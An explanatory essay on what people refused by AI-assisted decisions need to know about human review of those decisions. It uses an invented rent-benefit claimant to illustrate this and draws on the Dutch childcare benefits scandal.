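# Reasons for AI-assisted decisions: what people must know about human oversight to seek redress

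## AI-assisted decisions, human reviewers and reasons

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which an organisation relies partly on a computer system's score, prediction or recommendation. Welfare offices use such systems to assess claims, hospitals to support diagnoses, employers to sort applicants and banks to decide on credit. Some systems learn patterns from past cases, while others apply rules that people wrote in advance. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, and the person the decision is about is the decision subject.

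Many deployers have an employee, the reviewer, check the system's output before or after it takes effect. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer often cites this check as a safeguard. Its value as a safeguard depends on what the reviewer saw, could do and did, but decision subjects rarely learn this. In loan applications, policing and sentencing, they may not even be able to tell how far a human, a hand-written rule or a learned model made the decision, according to the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability*. Research has not helped them much either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that work on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and much less on the person affected by the decision.

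### A refusal, from claim to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant, works shifts for a catering firm and applies for help with her rent. She declares her usual monthly earnings and uploads her payslips. The benefits office matches her form against payroll and address records. The payroll record for March shows about three times what she declared, because the firm paid her several months of overdue holiday pay at once. Her March payslip lists the holiday pay on a separate line.

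A machine-learning model then compares her record with past claims and gives her claim a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely it is to break the income rules. Ruth's score is 84. The office pays claims that score under 70 without further checks and sends the rest to a reviewer with a proposal to refuse. If the model wrongly gave a claim 40, nobody would review it. Oversight therefore depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on the reviewers' competence, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues from a test of one such routing procedure. The test did not cover the reviewers themselves.

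The reviewer's screen shows Ruth's name, her score, the proposed refusal, a link to her file and two buttons, "confirm" and "change". Reviewers override the system when they change the result, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which they do so.

A day later the office sends Ruth a letter refusing her claim. The letter lists the three factors that raised her score most: payroll income above declared income, uneven monthly earnings, and a change of address in the past year. It ends with the sentence "A member of staff reviewed your case." Ruth has a month to appeal. She wants redress, meaning correction of a wrong decision or compensation for it, through a complaint, an appeal, a regulator or a court.

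### Three histories behind one letter

The reviewer may never have opened the file. He had sixty refusals in his queue that afternoon, ticked them all and pressed "confirm" once.

Or he opened it, found the line for holiday pay and thought the score was wrong. But selecting "change" needs a manager's code, and the manager would not give it, so the refusal went out.

Or he opened the file, found the holiday pay, looked up the office's rule that late payments count as income in the month they arrive, and concluded that the refusal was correct.

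Ruth gets the same letter in every version. The model produced the three factors before the reviewer saw the case, so nothing he did could change them. The office could also defend its sentence about the member of staff each time, though only barely when he never opened the file, because it would have to count a click as a review.

But Ruth's grounds for complaint differ in each case. If nobody opened the file, she can complain that the review never took place and demand one. She can also point to a payslip that no person has yet read. In some legal systems, she has further rights if no person really made the decision. If the manager blocked the reviewer, the office's own employee had already found the mistake. Ruth would want his note of it, and she can complain about the manager's refusal and the procedure that allowed it. If the reviewer read everything and agreed, a complaint about the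 review would rightly fail. She can still dispute whether the office reads the rule correctly, or whether anybody should lose their rent support over one late payment.

Ruth needs to know what the reviewer did even though she can appeal and send in the payslip again. If the appeal body decides the case afresh, her appeal may well succeed whatever the reviewer did. But she first has to decide whether to appeal, and from the letter she will probably gather that somebody has already looked at the payslip and was not persuaded. And if she wins without learning about the sixty ticks, the other fifty-nine claimants are no better off.

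In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for the habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look good. They ask who that person is, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They mostly criticise academic papers and suppliers' promotional material, but Ruth could ask the benefits office the same questions.

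### What counts as human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Only the full review among Ruth's three histories meets this definition. When the file was left unopened, nobody evaluated anything, and the blocked reviewer evaluated the score but could not intervene.

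The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The related phrase "meaningful human involvement" means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, rather than a formal sign-off. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policies consistently rule out rubber-stamping but set no standard for judging whether a review is more than that. They usually require that reviewers can override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on it. In Green's view, these requirements either do little to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet.

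A mandatory click can make a reviewer look more important than he is. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if it runs by itself but they can stop it or alter its result. The reviewer with his sixty ticks is a gate, because no letter goes out until he clicks. He is still not an overseer in the paper's sense, since an overseer has to be prepared for the job and in a position to monitor and intervene. If the office instead sent out refusals automatically after two days unless a reviewer stopped them, nobody would have to approve anything, but an attentive reviewer with a working stop button might protect Ruth better. Knowing that a person had to approve the refusal therefore tells her rather little.

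The reviewer is also only one part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into at least three layers. In a benefits office, one person would correct individual outputs, another would watch how the system behaves over many claims, and a third would enforce the legal requirements. A mistake that recurs whenever an employer pays late is much easier to see over many claims than in a single file. Ruth's letter mentions only the check on her own case.

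### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of a system at all, and arrived at four conditions. The EDPS adopted them with one change. In its wording, which is the easier one to apply to an office, they are these:

- The reviewer has the means to intervene. This fails if the "change" button does nothing, or if it disappears before anyone could read the file.
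- The reviewer has access to the relevant information. This fails if the screen shows the score but not the payslips.
- The reviewer has the authority to override. This fails if a manager must agree and never does, or if reviewers expect trouble whenever they depart from the score.
- The reviewer has fitting intentions, which here means wanting to catch wrong refusals. This fails if the office rewards reviewers for clearing the queue.

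Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a real example of the last failure and resembles Ruth's case. The system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override them in theory, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices on without a proper review.

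The EDPS replaced one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, self-control, with authority. Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues treat the power to make a real difference as part of their first condition, and they call a control that only seems to work a "pseudo-option". The blocked reviewer fails on both lists. A reviewer with full authority, good information and the best intentions who reaches Ruth's file at the end of a ten-hour shift might pass on the EDPS's list and fail on the original, so it seems worth keeping both in mind.

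According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, knowledge of the situation and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, a reviewer who could not change the result was not responsible for it, so Ruth's complaint belongs with the office that set up the review.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who meets every formal requirement may agree with a score for a poor reason, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues quote the standard description, in which people use the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is rational to focus on other things when a system is nearly always right, so the bias need not come from laziness. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Experts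 are susceptible too. The EDPS cites a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

A score can also anchor a reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who has seen the number 84 tends to notice whatever fits a high risk and overlook the rest. Even in a full review of Ruth's file, the reviewer may have reached his own conclusion, or he may have looked for confirmation of the score and found some. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the score, which would at least show any difference between the two. Without a step like this, it is hard for an outsider to tell why a reviewer agreed with the score. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in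 95% of cases. The EDPS remarks that so high a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions how independent the officers' judgement was.

### Explaining the model, the decision and the oversight

An explanation is an account of how a decision came about. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, starts from a dictionary definition and warns that the details people need differ with the person and the setting. In Ruth's case, at least three things need explaining, and the office has begun to explain only one.

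Explaining the model means showing how it arrived at 84. The three factors in the letter do this in part. A fuller account might add a counterfactual, such as that the score would have been 52 if the payroll figure had matched her form. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) warns that such accounts are selective, and with complex models nobody can verify them against the process that produced the score.

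Explaining the decision means showing how the office got from 84 to a refusal: the cut-off at 70, the income rule and the treatment of late payments. Ruth will also want a justification, an account of why the decision was right or permissible, which she can test against the rules and the facts. Kolářová and Schmude use "justification" a little more broadly, for the norms and values that guide a system's use, but they also distinguish how an outcome arose from why it should stand. Whether an office owes people such an account is a separate philosophical question. It is closely tied to accountability, the relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

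Explaining the oversight means showing what the reviewer saw, what he could change, what he did and what became of any doubts he had. Existing proposals nearly cover this. Britain's Alan Turing Institute separates explanations of an outcome from explanations of the process behind it, meaning how a team designed and deployed the system. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that people who want to contest a decision also need to know why the system was developed and deployed. An office could explain all of that without telling Ruth whether anyone opened her file. The legal scholar Johann Laux comes closer. According to the EDPS, he proposes that institutions make clear whether their human oversight is genuine or merely symbolic. For a single claim, this might take only a few lines stating that the reviewer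 opened the file, read the March payslip, applied the rule on late payments and was free to decide otherwise.

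## Why people are owed reasons, and how justification and accountability depend on each other

The benefits office could tell Ruth in a few lines what its reviewer did. Whether it owes her this information depends on why it owes her reasons for its decision. Several accounts explain why people are owed reasons, and some give much stronger support than others for telling her about the human check.

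### Grounds for giving reasons

The simplest argument for giving people reasons is respect for persons. An office that refuses someone rent support without explanation treats her as a case to process. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw held that coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) quote him in *The Case Against Explainability*, in a survey of the functions of reason-giving in law, and add that respect calls for reasons even where no appeal is possible. The losing side in a supreme court cannot appeal, but it can still criticise the court's reasons in public. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, similarly think that a hospital that refuses someone care may owe the patient a "morally sensible story" about the refusal, even if the story neither improves the decision nor gives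 the patient anything to act on.

Respect for the person doesn't determine how much the office must explain, and a courteous paragraph about the income rule might be enough. But it does seem to rule out a misleading explanation, so an office that mentions a review when nobody opened the file also seems to fail to show respect.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) derives the right from an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to plan one's conduct around their rules. If Ruth knows how the office counts late payments, she can press her employer to pay on time and challenge a mistake after it has happened. On the theory of rights that Vredenburgh uses, an interest grounds a right if it is weighty and widespread, if something persistently threatens it, and if the protection is necessary and not too burdensome. The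 threat that concerns her is opacity in hierarchical institutions in which people have not chosen to take part, such as a benefits office. She argues for rule-based explanations that are both causal and normative, which roughly means they cover which rules led to the outcome and what justifies those rules.

Such an explanation would cover the cut-off at 70 and the rule on late payments, but it might well leave out the sixty ticks. If the mistake was in the review, Ruth needs to know more than the rules, because she is unlikely to ask anyone to correct a review she believes went well.

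Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The rights they discuss include the one Ruth would be claiming, to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to a notice from MINT, the research group both are affiliated with, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*). All three objections have some force in Ruth's case. She can send in her payslip again without any explanation, nobody may be able to say exactly how a complex model arrived at 84, and a list of factors may not help her much. The objections have less force against a claim to know what the reviewer did. The office can probably find out from its own logs whether he opened the file, and the answer bears directly on whether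 she should appeal. Her claim can also rest on the office's own decision to cite the review, rather than on a general right to explanation.

Decision-makers also owe people reasons because they owe them due consideration. The political theorist Pamuk raises this point in *Beyond Transparency* when she discusses counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a better result. Usually many changes would do, so software has to pick one. If it picks the smallest change, or picks at random, the person may reasonably worry that her interests played no part in the choice. Pamuk refers readers to Grant, Behrends and Basl for more on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration.

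If the office owes Ruth consideration, it can wrong her even when its refusal is correct under the rules. She would be entitled to the consideration itself, and she could not know whether she had received it without some account of the review. Of the grounds for owing people reasons, this one most directly concerns what the reviewer did. It is also the most demanding, because an office that refused claims automatically and never made a mistake would still wrong everybody it refused. Many people would accept that conclusion for the removal of a child, but probably not for a parking permit.

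Lawyers tend to give more practical grounds. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four functions of reason-giving in law: it improves decisions, makes due process possible, acknowledges people as agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Reasons can do some of this because, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed, people who give one typically cite "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". If the office tells Ruth how it counts late payments, it has also said how it will treat the next claimant whose employer pays late.

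### The case against explanations by machines

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues set out these functions to argue that explanations of AI outputs mostly cannot perform them. Reason-giving in law works largely through its effect on a human decision-maker. Someone who knows she must write down her reasons takes more care and thinks about her reputation, her colleagues and the chance that a court will overturn her. A model has no reputation, and giving the affected person a software-generated explanation does not make the model more careful. In their view, such explanations fail at or are unsuited to the first three functions and excel only at the fourth. This worries them because an explanation that makes people accept a decision without improving it is a tool for manipulation, and large language models are good at writing such explanations. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes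 do people more harm than good.

This is a strong argument against a letter like Ruth's, which explains only the score. It is much weaker against explaining the oversight, because the reviewer is a human decision-maker and a duty to give reasons would affect him in the ways the paper describes. If he had to write what he found in each March payslip, he could not clear sixty claims with one click unless he invented sixty findings. The law does not always require reasons. Juries give none, but the paper notes that jurors are restrained by having to deliberate with one another. A reviewer who works through a queue alone lacks that restraint.

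The worry about authority also applies to human review. Saying "A member of staff reviewed your case" makes a refusal more acceptable and takes the office almost no effort. A longer account of the review could do the same more persuasively, unless someone can check whether it is true.

### What a forum needs, and what a justification needs

So far, accountability has meant a relation between an actor and a body that can question, judge and sanction it. This follows the definition published in 2007 by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who calls the body a forum. Pamuk draws on Bovens when she treats justification as part of a process that also involves questioning, debate and sanctions. In Ruth's case, the office is the actor, and the forum might be a tribunal, a regulator or a parliamentary committee.

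Accountability depends on justification because the forum needs something to judge. A regulator can see from outcomes alone that the office refused sixty claims in one afternoon, but it cannot judge whether the refusals were defensible until the office says which standard it used and how it applied that standard to the facts. Kolářová and Schmude quote earlier work on this point: "accountability requires justification and justification requires explanation". A tribunal that decides Ruth's claim afresh can correct the result without hearing from the office, but doing so does not hold anyone to account for the original decision.

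Justification also depends on accountability, as a recent case shows. Under the "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, the US State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. As Pamuk recounts, the government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, without specifics. It showed the students no evidence and did not say what part the tool had played. Either statement may have been accurate for a particular student, but a student who had only the statement could not tell, so the department risked little by making it.

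Requiring decision-makers to justify their decisions constrains them a little, though not much. Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can invent justifications, but still value the requirement as a check on power because it gives others something to examine. Schauer's point about generality also supports the requirement. If the office refuses Ruth because of the late-payment rule but pays another claimant in the same position, it has contradicted itself. However, only someone who can see both files could notice this, and Ruth can see only her own.

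Accountability and justification depend on each other, but not circularly, because neither has to exist before the other can. A forum needs a justification to assess, whereas a justification needs a forum only to be credible. A reviewer who read everything and applied the rule correctly had a good justification whether or not anyone could check it. Company accounts and audits depend on each other in the same way. The auditor cannot start without the accounts, and the accounts may be accurate before the audit, but a lender has little reason to believe them until they are audited.

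A forum such as a tribunal must also give reasons, and a higher court may review them, but at some point the checking stops. This does not seem to defeat the argument, because for Ruth's purposes it is enough that the office does not control what the checker sees or concludes.

Ruth also faces a more practical circle, which is harder to escape. To interest a regulator in the review, she needs some sign that it failed, but the signs are in the office's records, which she may not get until a regulator takes an interest. The office could break this circle by including a short account of the review in every refusal letter, which is one reason not to provide it only on request.

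### Whether the public is owed the justification

Pamuk would address the justification to the public. She distinguishes five things a government could justify: the decision in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, how and how well its developers trained it to do so, and its effects on society. Explanations of AI usually concern the individual case and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in terms ordinary people can follow, which she calls a system-level justification. It covers the data, algorithm, decision rule, human operators and outcomes as a whole.

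Pamuk borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between forensic accountability, where someone measures conduct against settled norms, and agent-centred accountability, where an agent answers to the people it acts for and they decide what counts as doing well. Machine-learning systems create new winners and losers, as a new policy does, so Pamuk thinks existing law cannot settle whether they are acceptable. Her best example is the British A-level algorithm of 2020, which used fixed rules and no machine learning. The government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and predicted grades instead, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. By Pamuk's account, the algorithm broke no law. But the government explained how its aim of limiting grade inflation had shaped the design and which schools lost out as a result. People could then see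 whom to blame, and after protests the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned.

A list of factors for each student would hardly have achieved that. Kolářová and Schmude likewise warn against leaving it to individuals to police whether a system is legitimate, and compare the result to cookie banners, which people click away. But a public justification cannot replace a private one, because a system with popular aims and good average results can still mishandle Ruth's file. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) considers proposals to publish a system's goals, performance, biases and the effectiveness of its human oversight. He argues that this would let people protest against the system as a whole, but they would still find it hard to challenge the reasoning in their own case.

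The two kinds of justification also need some of the same facts. Pamuk describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives call screeners in a Pennsylvania county a risk score for each child reported to them. The screeners combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Some found racial disparities in the predictions and argued that these had less effect only because the screeners mistrusted the tool. If that is right, the fairness of the whole system depended on how often and why screeners overrode the tool, and the public could not have judged the system from the model alone.

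### From reasons to reasons about oversight

The argument that the office owes Ruth an account of the review can now be set out in steps:

1. A deployer that refuses someone something important, such as housing support, medical treatment or a job, owes that person a justification.
2. Whoever owes a justification also owes support for the claims in it, in a form that the person or a body acting for them can check.
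3. When an AI output contributed to the refusal, the claim that a human checked it is part of what the deployer offers as justification.
4. A human check helps to justify a refusal only if it worked, meaning that the reviewer had the relevant information, could have changed the result and actually considered the case.
5. Therefore the deployer owes the person support for the claim that the check worked.

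The grounds above support premise 1 more easily for a benefits office than for an employer, since a rejected job applicant can usually apply elsewhere. Premise 2 follows from what a justification needs to be credible. It allows for a body acting on the person's behalf because some records contain other people's data or would show people how to cheat the system. Premise 4 is hard to deny, although people will disagree about how thorough a review must be to count as having worked.

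Premise 3 is the weakest, because a deployer can withdraw the claim. The office could delete its sentence about the member of staff and defend the refusal on its merits or by citing the system's reliability. Both defences have serious philosophical support.

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, and that an explanation is not what really matters to them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants the transfusion service to test him for a disease. This motivates the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Courts also separate the two kinds of reason. An appeal court may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours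 the police, but it reviews the reasons she gave, not her psychology. Similarly, a patient low on a kidney waiting list should ask whether medical need, the chances of success and fairness support his place. By the same reasoning, Ruth's refusal is justified if the late-payment rule supports it, regardless of how the reviewer spent his time.

This seems right about the outcome, since a refusal that nobody reviewed can still be correct. But an appeal court can ignore the trial judge's motives because she heard the evidence and wrote down her reasons. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. That would be so even if her written reasons were excellent, presumably because a judge who takes a bribe has not decided the case on its merits. A reviewer who confirms sixty files without opening them has not decided those cases on their merits either. Ruth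 needs only an account of what happened in the review, not access to the reviewer's private motives.

The office may also be unable to leave the reviewer out of its justification. Ruth's score is only an estimate, and no income rule makes a high score a ground for refusal, so somebody still has to establish that she was over the limit. A simple calculation may do this for a rent claim, but whether a treatment is necessary or an applicant suits a job depends more on judgement. If the model supplies only a prediction, the reviewer has to make that judgement, and a justification that omits him lacks the necessary finding.

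The other defence is that a sufficiently accurate system needs no further explanation. Buijsman sets out several versions of this view before criticising them. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable medical AI system without knowing how the system arrived at it. Their standard of reliability requires more than accuracy on a test. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail it whatever its score, because experts know that faces do not indicate criminality. London points out that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients suffer if doctors choose a less accurate system because it can be explained. Krishnan adds that the distribution of outcomes is enough to detect discrimination. These arguments carry weight, especially when a less accurate system could miss a diagnosis.

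Buijsman replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because the people using it may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Experiments covered in a later section support this. He also notes that someone can accept every fact in a decision and still object to the reasoning, but she has to know the reasoning before she can respond to it. He admits that if an opaque system still leads to better results, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

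Even the reliability view requires some facts about oversight. Buijsman reads it as a form of what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a fair procedure because it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a single verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure. Suppose the office measured its error rate in a test period when reviewers read every file. That rate is a poor guide to how often the office errs when nobody reads the files. Someone who cares only about reliability therefore has to know whether the reviews are taking place. An auditor could establish that from a sample, so this argument does not show that Ruth herself must be told. To show that, she has to rely on self-advocacy or due consideration.

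Buijsman's proposal makes the reviewer even more important. He would keep opaque systems from influencing the content of decisions. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims with good scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. The benefits office works in nearly the same way, except that its reviewer sees the score and a proposal to refuse. If the reviewer saw neither, the office could explain a refusal without mentioning the model. Its justification would then rest entirely on the employee's examination of the file, and a claimant would have good reason to ask whether the employee had examined it.

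### Why the reviewer needs reasons too

Even if the office shows that its reviewer opened the file and had the authority to change the result, the check may still have failed because nobody told him what the score was based on. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) develop this point in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a job. Hiring software recommends rejecting April, and Herbert does so. The software is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert has no reason to suspect a problem.

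Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. He therefore lacks knowledge of the situation, which is one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the death. Likewise, Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination. The developers may not have been able to foresee it either, so April may have nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues think this matters because people who can expect blame have an incentive to take care, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, was harmed through the actions of many people.

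The problem is worse when the reviewer and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among his top three, but the software leaves her out. He may be right and the software biased, or the software may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the software's reasons, he cannot tell which is true, so his choice to keep or drop her is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that combining reviewer and system therefore adds nothing when they agree, and leaves the reviewer with no sound way to decide when they disagree and his own reasons are less than conclusive. Yet that is when a second opinion should be useful.

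The first half of the dilemma seems too strong, since two independent assessments that agree do give some extra confidence. The second half is more persuasive, and they sensibly allow that a reviewer with conclusive reasons of his own does not need the system's, and that a track record sometimes shows whom to trust. The line for holiday pay on Ruth's payslip may well be conclusive about the gap in her income, but the reviewer cannot learn from it whether the model had also picked up something else. His screen showed the score but none of the three factors in Ruth's letter, so she knows more about the basis of the score than the reviewer who was supposed to check it.

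Baum and colleagues want the system to give him the kind of reasons one colleague gives another, meaning the few considerations that actually contributed most to the recommendation. Babic and colleagues doubt that the usual techniques can identify these considerations for complex models. Two leading methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simpler model to a single output after the fact, and Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. If they are right, an honest deployer with an opaque model can either have reviewers decide from the file without the score, as Buijsman's insurer does, or stop presenting reviewers' agreement with the score as a reason to believe it.

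## Dutch childcare benefits: reviewers not told why a family was flagged

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, ran its claims through a machine-learning model every month. It paid claims with low scores automatically and sent those with the highest scores to reviewers, who normally saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. Although this comes close to the arrangement Buijsman recommends, in which employees assess the doubtful claims without AI, the model became part of the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority, to which the agency then belonged, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Strict rules on repayment caused much of the harm to parents, which makes it harder to establish how much of it came from the missing reasons.

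### How the model selected applications

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, the state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a mistake in an application can leave a family with a large debt. The agency wanted to use the model to catch such mistakes before it paid. It also used the model, with different indicators, for rent benefit.

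Employees trained the model on past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators. For childcare, these included the family's income, its benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of care, and the distance between home and nursery.

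One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Foreign applicants are entitled to the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator of lawful residence. The agency dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because by then it predicted very little.

More than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, reviewers checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores, but how many applications they checked depended on how many reviewers were free. Over the model's lifetime, reviewers received about 26,000 childcare applications, or roughly 325 a month, and about 67,000 rent benefit applications.

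The reviewers' findings then became new training examples for the model. Since reviewers applied the rules strictly, the model presumably learned in part to find families who would have trouble with the paperwork. The agency also trained the model on randomly chosen applications, so it did not learn only from applications it had flagged, but reviewers probably judged the random ones just as strictly.

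### What the reviewers saw

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. It quotes the tax authority's statement that the reviewer "does not know why the system selects a case". Amnesty International relies on this finding. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), states that reviewers did not know the score either.

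All three confirmations go back to the tax authority's account of its own work, so they are not independent. The authority may have meant this account as reassurance, since nobody can defer to a score they have not seen. In April 2022 the ministry had to qualify the part about the score. It told parliament, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), that the agency had added scores to a screening team's assessments. That team could share them with fraud investigators and with some of the staff who reviewed applications by hand. Some reviewers may therefore have known that a family had a high score, but nothing in the letter suggests that they knew why.

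The reviewers otherwise had the power to decide whether a family was entitled to the benefit, which the model never did. They could look up the family's data, phone the family or ask for documents, and then approve, change or stop the payment. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, they most clearly lacked access to the relevant information.

Reviewers had to deal with the flag, which had already delayed the family's money, but they had no means of judging whether it was reasonable. The agency could fairly argue that they did not need the model's reasons to judge the application itself. If the law requires a signed contract with the nursery, the model's output makes no difference to whether the family has one.

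### From an unexplained flag to a stopped benefit

Suppose the model flags a family mainly because their nursery is 30 kilometres from their home. A reviewer who knows this can phone the family, learn that the mother works next door to the nursery, and release the payment. If he knows only that the application was sent to him for review, he has to check all of it, and the obvious way to do that is to ask for documents.

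Reviewers usually asked families for information. In December 2024 the agency published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study of what happened to people after the model had selected them. In its sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, reviewers had written to 448 families. New applicants received no benefit during the check, which sometimes took months. Families who already had the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

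The finance ministry admitted that the agency could then wrongly cut a family's benefit if the documents did not arrive, or if they arrived and the agency failed to record them properly. The agency had requested the documents because the model had flagged the family, but the gap in the paperwork became the reason for the decision. Even a reviewer who wanted to tell the parents why the agency had picked them could not have done so, and the parents could not correct a suspicion they did not know about.

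Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what information the authority considered false or missing often got no answer, and that the authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. Its sources are the 2020 parliamentary inquiry and a 2017 National Ombudsman report on 232 families, so its account covers the scandal as a whole, not only the families the model selected. The agency's study, however, found that 441 of the 448 letters clearly stated which information the family had to send. The agency's own employees made that assessment, though two outside professors validated the design and results of the sample. Both accounts may be right, because a letter can list the required documents without saying what aroused suspicion or what was wrong with the papers the family had already sent.

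Without the reasons for a flag, the Dutch reviewers also did not know that nationality had helped determine whose files they received. Like Herbert, the hiring manager in Baum and colleagues' example, they could take part in discrimination without knowing it, even if they applied the rules correctly to every file.

### The model, the strict rules and the fraud labels

The strict rules applied to everyone the authority checked, however it had picked them. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefit a family had received. This could easily be tens of thousands of euros. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to claim as much as possible.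 It kept to this strict reading of the law until the end of 2019.

In its study, the agency tried to separate the effects of the rules and the model. It compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 it had checked for other reasons, such as a high benefit amount, and found no sign that reviewers had treated the first group more harshly. Reviewers had phoned the family or a third party in 140 cases in the first group and 83 in the second. Leaving aside applicants whom the agency had sampled because they were victims of the scandal, the compensation authority has since recognised as victims 146 of 500 childcare applicants in the first group and 145 of 500 in the second.

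The largest difference was in how often reviewers marked a family so that all its later applications and changes went to manual review. They did this in 233 of the 600 childcare cases the model selected and in 186 of the other 600. The mark seldom led to new requests for documents, but it meant that one selection could affect a family's later claims.

The study cannot show whether people selected by the model lost their benefits more often, because the agency deliberately drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for both groups. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable, because the agency had often checked those people shortly before. Neither group includes families whom the agency paid without a check. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases the model sent them, while most other applications went through without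 a check. The model's main effect was probably to determine who would face the strict rules. According to the ministry's 2022 analysis, about 79,000 people were manually reviewed between 2014 and 2019 because the model had selected them, and single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

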